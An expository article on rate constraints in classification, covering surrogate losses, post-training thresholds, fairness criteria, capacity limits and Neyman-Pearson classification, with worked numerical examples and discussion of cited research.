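# Rate constraints in classification and the surrogate losses used to enforce them

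## What a rate constraint is and why ordinary training cannot enforce it

A rate constraint is a limit on how often a classifier makes a given kind of decision. A lender may want its credit model to approve at least 80% of applicants, or to approve men and women at similar rates. A bank may want its fraud filter to flag at most 1% of honest payments. Each of these limits concerns the fraction of cases that receive a positive decision. Engineers can add such a limit to training as a condition that the finished classifier must meet while making as few errors as possible.

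Rate constraints are difficult to enforce during training because they depend on counts. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a model's parameters in small steps, following the slope of the quantity to be minimised. A count has no useful slope because it stays the same under a small change and then jumps. Most methods therefore replace the count with a smooth function during training. Much of the research examines how well the original limit then holds on the training data, on new data and in the setting it was meant for.

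### Scores, thresholds and rates

A binary classifier sorts cases into a positive and a negative class, usually in two steps. The model first gives each case $x$ a numerical score $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The classifier then predicts positive if the score is at or above a threshold. Researchers in this field mostly set the threshold at 0, which loses no generality because adding a constant to every score has the same effect as moving the threshold. A positive prediction can be good or bad news, such as a loan granted or a tumour suspected.

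Counting predictions takes one more piece of notation, the indicator $I[\cdot]$, a function equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. For a set $D$ of $|D|$ cases, the positive rate and the negative rate are

$$p^+(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} I[f(x;\theta)\ge 0],\qquad p^-(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} I[f(x;\theta)<0].$$

The positive and negative rates always add up to 1. The positive rate is also called coverage. Square brackets after a set select part of it, so $D[y=1]$ is the set of cases in $D$ whose true label $y$ is positive, and $p^+(D[y=1])$ is the share of those cases that the classifier labels positive.

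Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, define a rate constraint as a limit on a weighted sum of such rates over one or more sets of cases:

$$\big[\alpha_1\,p^+(D_1)+\beta_1\,p^-(D_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\alpha_K\,p^+(D_K)+\beta_K\,p^-(D_K)\big]\ \le\ \kappa .$$

The user chooses the sets $D_k$, the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, and the limit $\kappa$. The "at most" in the formula also covers lower bounds, since requiring at least 80% positive predictions is the same as requiring at most 20% negative ones. The initial weights can be negative. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) point out in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* that, because the two rates on a set sum to 1, any weighted sum of rates can be rewritten as a weighted sum with non-negative weights plus a constant.

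Ordinary training minimises an average loss $\ell$, which measures how badly each score fits the true label, plus a regularisation term $R(\theta)$ that discourages overfitting. Training with rate constraints keeps this objective and adds conditions. In the simplest example that Cotter and colleagues give, with $N$ training cases, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \ell(f(x_j;\theta),y_j)+R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N I[f(x_j;\theta)\ge 0]\ \ge\ 0.8 .$$

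In general there are $m$ such conditions, each with its own sets and weights. A model that meets all of them is feasible. The constraint violation is the amount by which a model misses a limit, and it is negative when the model does better than the limit requires. With the 80% minimum, a model with 74% positive predictions has a violation of six percentage points, and one with 83% has a violation of minus three points.

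An engineer could instead add the shortfall to the loss with a fixed weight. The weight sets how much the shortfall counts relative to errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the model meets the required rate. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this approach is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

### Common goals written as rates

A cap on the plain positive rate often comes from limited capacity. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, give the example of a medical screening programme that can carry out at most fifty follow-up MRI scans a day. They allow the classifier to flag at most a share $b\pi$ of all cases, where $\pi$ is the share of the population with the rare condition and $b$ is a number the user picks. If 1% of patients are ill, $b=1$ allows the classifier to flag 1% of patients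 and $b=2$ allows 2%. The aim is to catch as many ill patients as possible within that cap. In their account, exceeding the cap also does harm, because if the classifier flags a hundred patients for fifty scans and the staff choose among them at random, on average half of the correctly flagged patients get no scan.

Many other goals have the same form with a suitable choice of sets. In the table, $h$ is the older model that the new one will replace, $S$ is a slice of the data such as one country, and $A$ and $B$ are two groups of people. The number $a$ is the share of $S$ with a positive label, and $c$ is the share of $D$ that the older model predicts positive.

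| Goal | Written with rates | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $p^+(D)$ | No |
| Recall (true positive rate) | $p^+(D[y=1])$ | Yes |
| False positive rate | $p^+(D[y=0])$ | Yes |
| Accuracy on a slice | $a\,p^+(S[y=1])+(1-a)\,p^-(S[y=0])$ | Yes |
| Churn against an older model | $c\,p^-(D[h=1])+(1-c)\,p^+(D[h=0])$ | No |
| Demographic parity | $p^+(D_A)=p^+(D_B)$ | No |
| Equal opportunity | $p^+(D_A[y=1])=p^+(D_B[y=1])$ | Yes |

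Recall is the number of true positives divided by the number of actual positives (true positives plus false negatives). The 2018 draft by Cotter and colleagues misprints this definition, putting false positives in the denominator instead of false negatives, which gives precision. The draft's table of metrics defines recall correctly. Precision and the area under the ROC curve can also be brought into this framework, but they take more work because precision is a ratio of two counts that both depend on the model, and the area involves many thresholds at once.

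Three of the goals in the table need no true labels. Labels cost money, while unlabelled cases are often plentiful. Labelled examples also tend to come from wherever they were convenient to collect. With a coverage constraint, an engineer can train on those examples and impose the limit on a large unlabelled sample from the population where the classifier will be used. Goh and colleagues give the example of a company that can afford to send a printed catalogue to 10% of its customers. Checking that limit requires a customer list, but not knowledge of who would have bought something. Demographic parity, however, requires knowing who belongs to which group, and an organisation may lack that information even when it has recorded every outcome.

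Equal opportunity compares the groups only on people whose label is positive. If a classifier awards free school lunches to half of the deserving children on the east side of a town, it must also award them to half of the deserving children on the west side. The constraint does not cover the other children, so the classifier could still give lunches to many undeserving children on one side and to none on the other. Equalised odds prevents this by also requiring equal false positive rates.

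Churn is the share of cases on which the new model's prediction differs from the old one's. Goh and colleagues explain that limiting it reduces the labeling needed to test a new model. A team that compares every new candidate on the same test set will slowly fit its models to that set. To avoid this, it can draw fresh cases each time and label only those on which the two models disagree. If the model in use is right on 70% of cases and the candidate on 75%, the number of labels needed depends on their churn. At best, they disagree on 5% of cases, the candidate is right on all of them, and a dozen or so labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is better. At worst, the old model alone is right on 25% of cases and the new one alone on 30%, so they disagree on 55%. The wins and losses then nearly cancel, and reaching the same conclusion takes close to a thousand labels.

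Cotter and colleagues add a variant of churn that counts a changed prediction only where the old model was right, so the new model is free to correct the old one's mistakes. Unlike ordinary churn, this variant requires labels. They also describe a related group-level constraint, which requires the new model to give each group positive decisions at least as often as the old model did.

A constraint can apply to a dataset that shares no examples with the training set. Cotter and colleagues describe a news site with a huge record of clicks, many of which reflect a catchy headline more than interest in the article. The site could train on the clicks and also require, say, 70% accuracy on a small set labelled by experts, who mark articles with nothing but a catchy headline as negative. Similarly, Goh and colleagues collect examples that would be embarrassing to misclassify and require the classifier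 to get some proportion of them right. They advise extreme care, since such a constraint can make the problem infeasible.

### Slack

Exact equality between two rates is rarely a sensible requirement. If one group has 300 cases and the other 170, their positive rates can be equal only at multiples of 10%. Practitioners therefore include a tolerance, called slack, in the constraint, which can be additive or multiplicative.

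Additive slack bounds the difference between two rates. For example, $p^+(D)-p^+(D_k)\le 0.05$ means that group $k$'s rate may be at most five percentage points below the overall rate. Multiplicative slack bounds the ratio, as in the 80% rule in US law, which has the form $p^+(D_A)\ge 0.8\,p^+(D_B)$. Which is stricter depends on the reference rate. If it is 40%, the additive constraint allows a group's rate to fall to 35% and the multiplicative one allows 32%. If it is 5%, the additive constraint allows a rate of zero, while the multiplicative one still requires at least 4%.

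In the experience of Cotter and colleagues, additive slack is more likely than multiplicative slack to produce reasonable solutions for many constraints. They warn about limiting each group's false positive rate to 125% of the overall rate, because training also changes the overall rate, and raising it loosens the limit.

In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 harmless cases, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. It wrongly flags 18 in A (2%) and 8 in B (8%), so the overall false positive rate is 2.6%. The limit for each group is 1.25 times the overall rate, or 3.25%, which B far exceeds. Cutting B's false positives from 8 to 2 would satisfy the constraint. Wrongly flagging 38 more people in A would also satisfy it, without helping anyone in B, because the overall rate would rise to 6.4% and the limit to exactly 8%.

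Additive slack does not rule this out. If the tolerance is fixed at the 0.65 points that the ratio allowed at the start, flagging 48 more people in A also satisfies the constraint. This bad remedy requires flagging more people than it does under the ratio, where the tolerance has grown to 1.6 points. Which remedy training arrives at depends on the loss. Training will favour the 38 extra errors if B's harmless cases look so much like its real positives that clearing six harmless cases would mean missing many real positives.

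An absolute cap, such as a false positive rate of at most 3% in every group, cannot be met by making another group's rate worse, because each group's limit is independent of the others' rates. Cotter and colleagues see a related advantage in requiring a minimum accuracy for every group. When some groups are harder to classify than others, equalising their accuracy may require a degenerate classifier that performs well on none of them. When two inequalities replace an equality, they recommend leaving a gap between the upper and lower bounds to make the optimisation more stable. They also recommend defining constraints on larger sets of examples. In a set of 50, one changed prediction moves the rate by two percentage points.

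### Why the gradient is zero

Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the objective would change with a tiny change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the objective. This works for the usual losses because they change whenever any score changes, whereas a rate can stay the same. Suppose five cases have scores of 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.6. Three are at or above 0, so the positive rate is 60%, and the target is 80%. The simplest change to the model adds the same small amount to every score.

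| Added to every score | The five scores | Positive rate | Average of the sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3, −1.6 | 60% | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.2, 1.0, 0.5, −0.2, −1.5 | 60% | 57.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.3, 1.1, 0.6, −0.1, −1.4 | 60% | 59.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.7, 0.0, −1.3 | 80% | 61.4% |

The first two increases move the fourth case closer to the threshold, as the constraint requires, but leave the positive rate unchanged. At 0.3 the case reaches the threshold and the rate jumps by twenty percentage points. The derivative of the rate is zero between jumps and undefined at them.

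The same holds for a neural network with millions of parameters and for a set of a million cases. With more cases, the steps are smaller and a plot of the rate looks smoother, but as long as no score is exactly on the threshold, a small enough change in the parameters moves no case across it. The gradient of the rate is therefore zero, and giving the constraint a larger weight leaves it at zero. If training starts at a rate of 60%, the gradient doesn't show how to reach 80%, or even that the constraint is violated.

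The usual remedy is to replace the indicator with a surrogate, a smooth or convex function that gives training a gradient to follow. The last column of the table uses a common surrogate, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 as the score $z$ grows. The sigmoid's average increases by nearly two percentage points with each row, which gives gradient descent a direction to move. But that average is only about 61% when the counted rate is 80%, so limiting the average to a given value does not limit the counted rate to that value.

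The number of errors, like a rate, is based on counts, so for decades training has minimised a smooth loss instead, in the hope that errors fall with it. This objective doesn't require the loss to reach a particular value, whereas a constraint sets a limit that the rate itself must meet. A model that satisfies a smoothed version of "at least 80%" may approve 70% of applicants or 95%.

Cotter and colleagues list two further obstacles. First, with a neural network, both the objective and the constraints are non-convex, so the standard theory of constrained optimisation no longer guarantees a solution. Second, a rate depends on its whole data set, so just checking whether the model currently meets the limit requires a pass over every case. Stochastic gradient descent is fast because it uses only a few cases at a time.

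### From label regularisation to rate constraints

An early method avoided the count altogether. In 2007 Mann and McCallum, in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, wanted to train classifiers from very few labels, sometimes one per class, with the help of many unlabelled cases. Their extra source of information was a rough knowledge of class shares, for example that about 60% of the personal home pages on a university's site belong to students. The method, label regularisation, averages the model's predicted probabilities over the unlabelled set $U$ and penalises the distance between that average and the known shares $\tilde p$:

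$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_y \tilde p(y)\log\frac{\tilde p(y)}{\hat p(y)},\qquad \hat p(y)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so the penalty has a gradient. But Mann and McCallum report that a model can satisfy the penalty and still predict the wrong class shares. With three classes and target shares of 50%, 35% and 15%, training sometimes finds a model that gives exactly those probabilities to every case. The average probabilities then match the target perfectly, but the first class is always the most probable, so every case receives that label and the predicted shares are 100%, 0% and 0%. Mann and McCallum countered this with an adjustment that makes each prediction more confident. They used the class shares as a means to improve accuracy, so an approximate match was good enough.

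In 2016, Goh and colleagues focused on the limits themselves. They grouped coverage, churn, recall and several fairness goals as "dataset constraints" and wrote them all as sums of positive and negative rates. Their algorithm handled only linear classifiers, and Cotter and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, later described it as rather slow and hard to extend beyond a handful of constraints. The 2018 draft renamed these conditions "rate constraints", which the researchers considered more precise because their distinguishing feature is that they concern rates of positive and negative decisions. The draft also moved to non-linear models trained by stochastic gradients. The version by Cotter, Jiang and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2019) kept the new term.

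Google's *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (2020) announced TFCO, a library that lets practitioners use the method to train on several metrics at once, such as the precision on members of certain groups. The project's page on the Python package index (PyPI), *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization*, describes rates as the proportions of the training data on which some event occurs. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) report in *Cooper* that TFCO is no longer actively maintained. Their own library is written for PyTorch, the framework to which much of the research community has moved, and includes the technique that Cotter and colleagues developed for constraints without usable gradients.

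Limits on a smoothed average are still used alongside limits on the count, and the wording does not always distinguish them. The theory paper *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) caps what it calls a subgroup's positive rate at a level $\gamma$, but the capped quantity is the average of a clipped sigmoid. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate their case for constraints with a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. Their training method produces a 70% average across a wide range of settings. But the constraint applies to probabilities, so a model that gave every case a 70% probability of belonging to that class would satisfy it while assigning every case to the class.

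## Meeting a fixed share of positives by moving the threshold

The simplest way to meet a limit on the positive rate is to set the threshold after training the model as usual. An engineer ranks the cases by score and accepts the required share with the highest scores. A lender that must approve 80% of 1,000 applicants approves the 800 with the highest scores, so the threshold is the 800th-highest score. Counting approvals causes no trouble here because this method doesn't need the gradient of the count.

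If the scores are the true probabilities, no other selection of that size has fewer expected errors. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that case $x$ is positive. Accepting $x$ is a mistake with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability $\eta(x)$. If the lender accepts a set $S$, the expected number of errors is

$$\sum_{\text{all }x}\eta(x)+\sum_{x\in S}\big(1-2\eta(x)\big).$$

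The first sum is the same for every choice of $S$. For a given number of acceptances, the second sum is smallest when $S$ contains the cases with the highest probabilities. This choice also maximizes the expected number of positives in $S$, which is the sum of $\eta(x)$ over $S$. The proof relies only on the order of the cases, so a score that exaggerates every probability works just as well if it ranks the cases correctly.

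### The multiplier as a shift of the threshold

The usual tool for constrained problems, the Lagrangian, leads to the same rule. It adds each constraint to the objective with a non-negative weight, called a multiplier. For a cap on the positive rate, the quantity to minimise is the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the positive rate. A positive prediction for $x$ then costs $1-\eta(x)+\lambda$ and a negative one costs $\eta(x)$, so the positive prediction is cheaper when

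$$\eta(x)>\frac{1+\lambda}{2}.$$

The threshold is the ordinary one half when $\lambda=0$ and rises to 0.7 when $\lambda=0.4$. For a minimum positive rate, $\lambda$ multiplies the negative rate instead, and the threshold falls to $(1-\lambda)/2$. If some $\lambda$ produces exactly the permitted rate, the resulting rule is optimal. Any other classifier has at least as large a penalised sum, so if its positive rate is no higher, its error rate cannot be lower.

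The multiplier also measures how much error the constraint adds at the margin. Suppose that the sigmoids of the five scores in the earlier example (89%, 71%, 60%, 43% and 17%) are the true probabilities. Reaching 80% positives means classifying the fourth case as positive, which raises its chance of error from 43% to 57%, or by about 0.15. The multiplier that lowers the threshold to 43% is also about 0.15.

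When scores are tied, a single threshold may not meet the target. A small decision tree, for example, may produce only a handful of different scores. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants score above 0.6, another 100 score exactly 0.6, and the lender has to approve 200. A threshold of 0.6 approves 250 people, and any higher threshold approves at most 150. The lender can approve 200 on average by giving each tied applicant a 50% chance. This lottery adds no expected errors over other ways of choosing among the tied applicants, because they all have the same probability. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of several models at random for each decision, here one of two thresholds.

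### Limited capacity

Fraiman and Fraiman also derive the best classifier under their cap of $b\pi$ on the flagged share. Let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be the densities of the features among rare and ordinary cases. Their optimal rule flags $x$ when the likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ exceeds a value $\gamma^*$, chosen so that the flagged share is exactly $b\pi$. This result closely parallels the Neyman-Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing. The rule is equivalent to the top-share rule because the probability of being a rare case rises with the likelihood ratio.

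A classifier that simply minimises errors applies a threshold of $(1-\pi)/\pi$ to the same likelihood ratio. The capacity rule therefore matches that classifier if the rare class's share is taken to be $\pi'$ instead of $\pi$, where $(1-\pi')/\pi'=\gamma^*$. For example, if 1% of patients are ill, the ordinary classifier flags only those with a ratio above 99. If the programme has capacity to flag patients down to a ratio of 19, it should act as though 5% were ill. A patient at that cut-off has a 16% chance of being ill. Reweighting the classes or adding synthetic examples also changes the assumed share, but doesn't tie it to capacity.

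A rule that maximises detection uses all the capacity, so the capacity rule can differ from the ordinary classifier even when the ordinary classifier stays within the cap. Fraiman and Fraiman remark that the two always coincide in that case, but this does not follow from their definition. In their one-dimensional example, the ordinary classifier flags nobody over a wide range of settings, while the capacity rule always flags some cases.

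To compare classifiers that flag too many cases with those that keep to the cap, they define a capacity-adjusted detection rate:

$$M=\text{recall}\times\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{b\pi}{\text{share flagged}}\right).$$

If staff can handle only 2% of cases, the formula gives $0.8\times0.4=0.32$ for a classifier that flags 5% with a recall of 80%, because staff can handle only 40% of the flagged cases. A classifier that flags 2% with a recall of 45% is better, at 0.45. The formula assumes that staff choose at random among the flagged cases, as in the MRI example. This is too pessimistic if they can see the classifier's scores and start with the highest.

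The experiments use records of 25,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients, 22.1% of whom defaulted the following month. Fraiman and Fraiman resampled the data to lower the default rate to between 0.5% and 5%. They trained on 8,000 clients, keeping half of these to set the threshold. With 2% defaulters and $b=3$, an ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an $M$ of about 0.0016, while the version with a capacity threshold had about 0.30. A bank with 10,000 clients, 200 future defaulters and time to review 600 clients would therefore find about 60 defaulters with the capacity threshold and fewer than one without it. The reported 187-fold improvement mostly reflects a weak baseline, because the ordinary forest flags almost nobody when defaults are rare. Reviewing 600 clients at random would find 12 defaulters, so the capacity threshold does about five times as well as chance.

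However, moving the threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. Fraiman and Fraiman show that when the score is fixed, learning under the cap is the same as thresholding afterwards, and any further gain must come from changing the score. In one test, they tuned a nearest-neighbour classifier to catch as many defaulters as possible within the cap. At every level of imbalance, it beat a version tuned for accuracy and thresholded afterwards, with the largest gains where defaults were rarest.

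They also built a capacity-aware support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM computes its score from a subset of the training examples called support vectors, typically around 100 in this experiment. The new version starts with none and repeatedly adds the example that most increases $M$, up to 30. In most settings it had a higher $M$ than the ordinary SVM with a capacity threshold, and the gains grew with $b$. But the experiment compared only SVMs, using settings fixed in advance, and left out the random forest, which had been the best of the thresholded methods.

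Capacity can also override other aims. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, look for the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the largest gap in recall between groups. They then apply the higher of that threshold and the lowest one that fits capacity. Capacity set the threshold in over 80% of the configurations they tested. Their rule stays within capacity, but another threshold that also does so may have a smaller weighted sum, because the gap between groups can rise and fall as the threshold moves. They use one threshold for everyone because the law limits the use of separate cut-offs for different groups.

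### Separate thresholds for groups

A single threshold generally gives different rates to groups whose scores are distributed differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, therefore set a threshold for each group after training. For demographic parity, the Lagrangian shows how far each threshold moves. If groups $A$ and $B$ make up shares $q_A$ and $q_B$ of the population, adding $\lambda\,(p^+(D_A)-p^+(D_B))$ to the error rate gives the thresholds

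$$t_A=\frac{1+\lambda/q_A}{2},\qquad t_B=\frac{1-\lambda/q_B}{2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ may be negative, because the constraint is an equality.

In an invented example, groups $A$ and $B$ each have 1,000 loan applicants. In group $A$, 350 people have an 80% chance of repaying, 280 have a 60% chance, 190 have a 40% chance and 180 have a 20% chance. In group $B$, the corresponding numbers are 100, 200, 300 and 400.

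| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Recall in A | Recall in B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 for both | 630 | 300 | 80% | 50% | 594 |
| Equal opportunity: B's threshold lowered to 0.4 | 630 | 600 | 80% | 80% | 654 |
| Equal opportunity: A's threshold raised to 0.8 | 350 | 300 | 50% | 50% | 650 |
| Demographic parity, with a lottery among ties | 600 | 600 | 77% | 80% | 660 |

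Lowering $B$'s threshold gives people who would repay an 80% chance of approval in either group. Raising $A$'s threshold instead gives them a 50% chance in either group and causes four fewer errors, so a lender who minimizes errors subject only to equal opportunity will raise $A$'s threshold. This turns away 168 people in $A$ who would have repaid and approves nobody new in $B$. Requiring a recall of at least 80% in each group rules out this option.

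Equalised odds is harder to achieve because the true and false positive rates must both match across groups. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves, and two groups' curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier accepts nobody or everybody. A classifier that chooses randomly between two thresholds can also reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on the curve. Hardt and colleagues use this to find the best point that every group can reach. The classifier must then be as inaccurate for the best-predicted group as for the worst-predicted one.

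"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) estimates how much profit a lender would lose under each rule, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. A single threshold for everyone keeps 99.3% of the profit earned with the most profitable thresholds, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The paper counts a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a new loan, partly to make the differences between the rules easier to see. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real lender's costs.

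Other goals need other kinds of threshold. Equal precision, for example, means that the same share of positive predictions is correct in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that this goal can require an upper bound in some groups, so that the classifier accepts the people who score below the cut-off.

### Whether constrained training is necessary

If thresholds can impose these limits, there may be little reason to put them into training. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the score is the true probability given all the features and the group, the best rule based on score and group alone is at least as good as any constrained model. Their proof converts any classifier into a rule that uses only score and group. For each person, the rule draws someone at random with the same score and group, and applies the classifier's decision on that second person to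 the first. The true label depends on the features only through the score, so the new rule has the same error rate and the same rates in each group as the original. For an imperfect score, they bound the extra loss by a multiple of the score's distance from the ideal one.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether real scores come close enough. They trained 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios, using six datasets, mostly from the US census. Some models came from ordinary learners and others from five fairness methods that alter the data or the training. The goal was equalised odds with varying amounts of slack.

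Earlier studies often compared thresholds set for exact equality with training methods that allowed some slack, or used base models of different quality. To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt expressed the choice of thresholds under a given slack as a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which resets a constrained model's group thresholds for the best accuracy, ignoring the constraint, to show how good the underlying scores are. They picked the model with the most accurate scores on validation data and adjusted its thresholds to every level of slack. On test data, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. One of the leading constrained-training methods took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model it was built on.

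On three of the five census tasks, however, the winning scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method had found better scores, and suggest extra computation as one possible reason. Their results are strong evidence that thresholds can impose the constraint, but weaker evidence that fairness methods add nothing to training. The results also cover only equalised odds on tabular data with known group membership, and Cruz and Hardt did not test the method of Cotter and colleagues.

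Later work on a smaller scale supports the same conclusion. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), threshold rules clearly outperform a method that trains for accuracy and fairness together. Only the threshold rules could use group membership, but the paper attributes the gap to limitations of the training algorithm.

Thresholds can also fail in practice. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group thresholds to eight prediction tasks. Random forests fit their training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records worked poorly for new people. On a small school dataset, the gap in positive rates between male and female students grew from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training records, the gap shrank to 0.007.

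In another of Narla's tasks, using separate thresholds for each income band nearly equalised the predicted rates of loan default, at about 40% in every band. The original model had predicted a rate of under 4% overall, and the true rate was 20%. Part of the increase may come from a change of objective, since the new thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. Narla did not separate the two effects.

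### Where training can still do better

Moving the threshold after training relies on the score keeping the information that the constrained rule needs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the score loses that information. In one version, the two labels are equally likely, group membership matches the label 90% of the time and a single feature matches it 80% of the time. A classifier trained to make the fewest errors predicts from group membership alone. If it outputs only this prediction, a later correction can achieve equalised odds only by ignoring both the prediction and group membership, which leaves an error rate of 50%. Constrained training could use the feature instead, which satisfies equalised odds with an error rate of 20%.

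Thresholding the true probabilities would have avoided the problem. Depending on the feature, they are 0.97 or 0.69 in one group and 0.31 or 0.03 in the other. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second recovers the rule that follows the feature. But a restricted model may not be able to represent these probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model limited to a few features also keeps group membership and drops the useful feature. They recommend applying the constraint during training and then correcting the resulting classifier on fresh data.

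Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of such failures in their data, perhaps because gradient boosting comes close to the true probabilities on tabular data. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cite a more general condition under which thresholding matches constrained training, namely that the scores are multicalibrated. Roughly, this means the predicted probabilities are right on average within each of a large family of subgroups.

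A second difficulty arises when the classifier does not know a person's group at decision time. A model trained with constraints needs group labels only in its training data. Xian and Zhao offer an alternative that estimates the probability $g_k(x)$ that a person belongs to group $k$. For two classes and ordinary errors, their rule amounts to predicting positive when

$$\eta(x)>\frac{1+\sum_k g_k(x)\,\lambda_k}{2}.$$

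The method shifts each person's threshold by an average of the groups' multipliers, weighted by that person's chance of belonging to each group. It needs group labels to fit the membership model, and errors in that model can leave the constraint unmet.

Limits on overlapping groups raise the number of thresholds. Two sexes, five age bands and ten regions make 100 combinations, some with very few people, but the formula above needs only 17 multipliers, one for each sex, age band and region. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, handle several fairness criteria at once by mixing thresholds within each group. On two standard datasets, they met approximate demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision at the same time, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They warn that threshold estimates can be very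 sensitive to noise, and that with small samples the limits may become impossible to meet together.

Some rate constraints involve information that the original score lacks. One example is the news site that trains on clicks but also wants 70% accuracy on expert labels. If a good article and an empty one with a catchy headline attract the same clicks, they get the same score, and no threshold on that score can separate them. The site has to use the expert labels when training the model.

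## Neyman-Pearson classification and limits on one kind of error

Many limits concern only one kind of mistake. An email provider may allow its filter to delete at most 1% of genuine messages and, within that limit, want it to catch as much spam as possible. Statisticians call a false positive a type I error and a false negative a type II error. Neyman-Pearson classification looks for the classifier with the lowest type II error rate among those whose type I error rate is at most a chosen level $\alpha$:

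$$\min_\theta\ P\big(f(x;\theta)<0\mid y=1\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(f(x;\theta)\ge 0\mid y=0\big)\le\alpha .$$

The probabilities refer to all future cases, not to the sample at hand. By convention, the class that most needs protection from error gets the negative label, whatever "negative" means in everyday use. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the negative label to cancer patients, so a type I error is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) gives it to healthy people and limits the share of them sent for unnecessary treatment.

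### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

If the distributions of both classes are known, a basic result in hypothesis testing gives the best rule. Like the capacity rule in the previous section, it depends on the likelihood ratio $L(x)=f_1(x)/f_0(x)$, here the density of the features among positives divided by their density among negatives. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, as Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, state it, says that the optimal rule predicts positive with probability

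$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}1 & L(x)>k\\[2pt] \dfrac{\alpha-P_0(L>k)}{P_0(L=k)} & L(x)=k\\[6pt] 0 & L(x)<k,\end{cases}$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of the negatives and $k$ is the cut-off at which the type I error is exactly $\alpha$. The middle line is a lottery among tied cases, like the one for tied loan applicants in the previous section.

The proof is short. Take any other rule $\phi'$ with a type I error of at most $\alpha$. Where $L(x)>k$, the optimal rule has $\phi=1$, so $\phi-\phi'$ is at least zero and $f_1-kf_0$ is positive. Where $L(x)<k$, neither is positive. The product $(\phi-\phi')(f_1-kf_0)$ is therefore never negative, and adding it up over all $x$ gives

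$$\text{power}(\phi)-\text{power}(\phi')\ \ge\ k\,\big(\alpha-\text{type I error}(\phi')\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Power is the share of positives that the rule catches, which is the same as recall.

Tong and colleagues give an example with a single feature $x$, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes and has mean 0 among negatives and mean 2 among positives. The likelihood ratio $e^{2x-2}$ rises with $x$, so the best rule is a threshold on $x$. With $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is 1.645 and the rule correctly classifies 64% of the positives. The likelihood-ratio cut-off $k$, which is also the multiplier of the constraint, is about 3.6, so a small increase in $\alpha$ raises power by about 3.6 times that increase.

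### When the distributions are unknown

In practice, an engineer has only a sample from each class. Scott and Nowak point out that this makes an absolute guarantee impossible, because an improbable training sample can still lead to an arbitrarily bad classifier. Any guarantee about the two errors can hold only on average or with high probability.

Their own method considers only classifiers whose type I error on the sample is at most $\alpha$ plus a small tolerance, and picks the one that misses the fewest positive examples in the sample. With high probability, the true type I error is then only slightly above $\alpha$, and the type II error is close to the best that the chosen family of classifiers can achieve. The tolerance shrinks as the number of negative examples grows.

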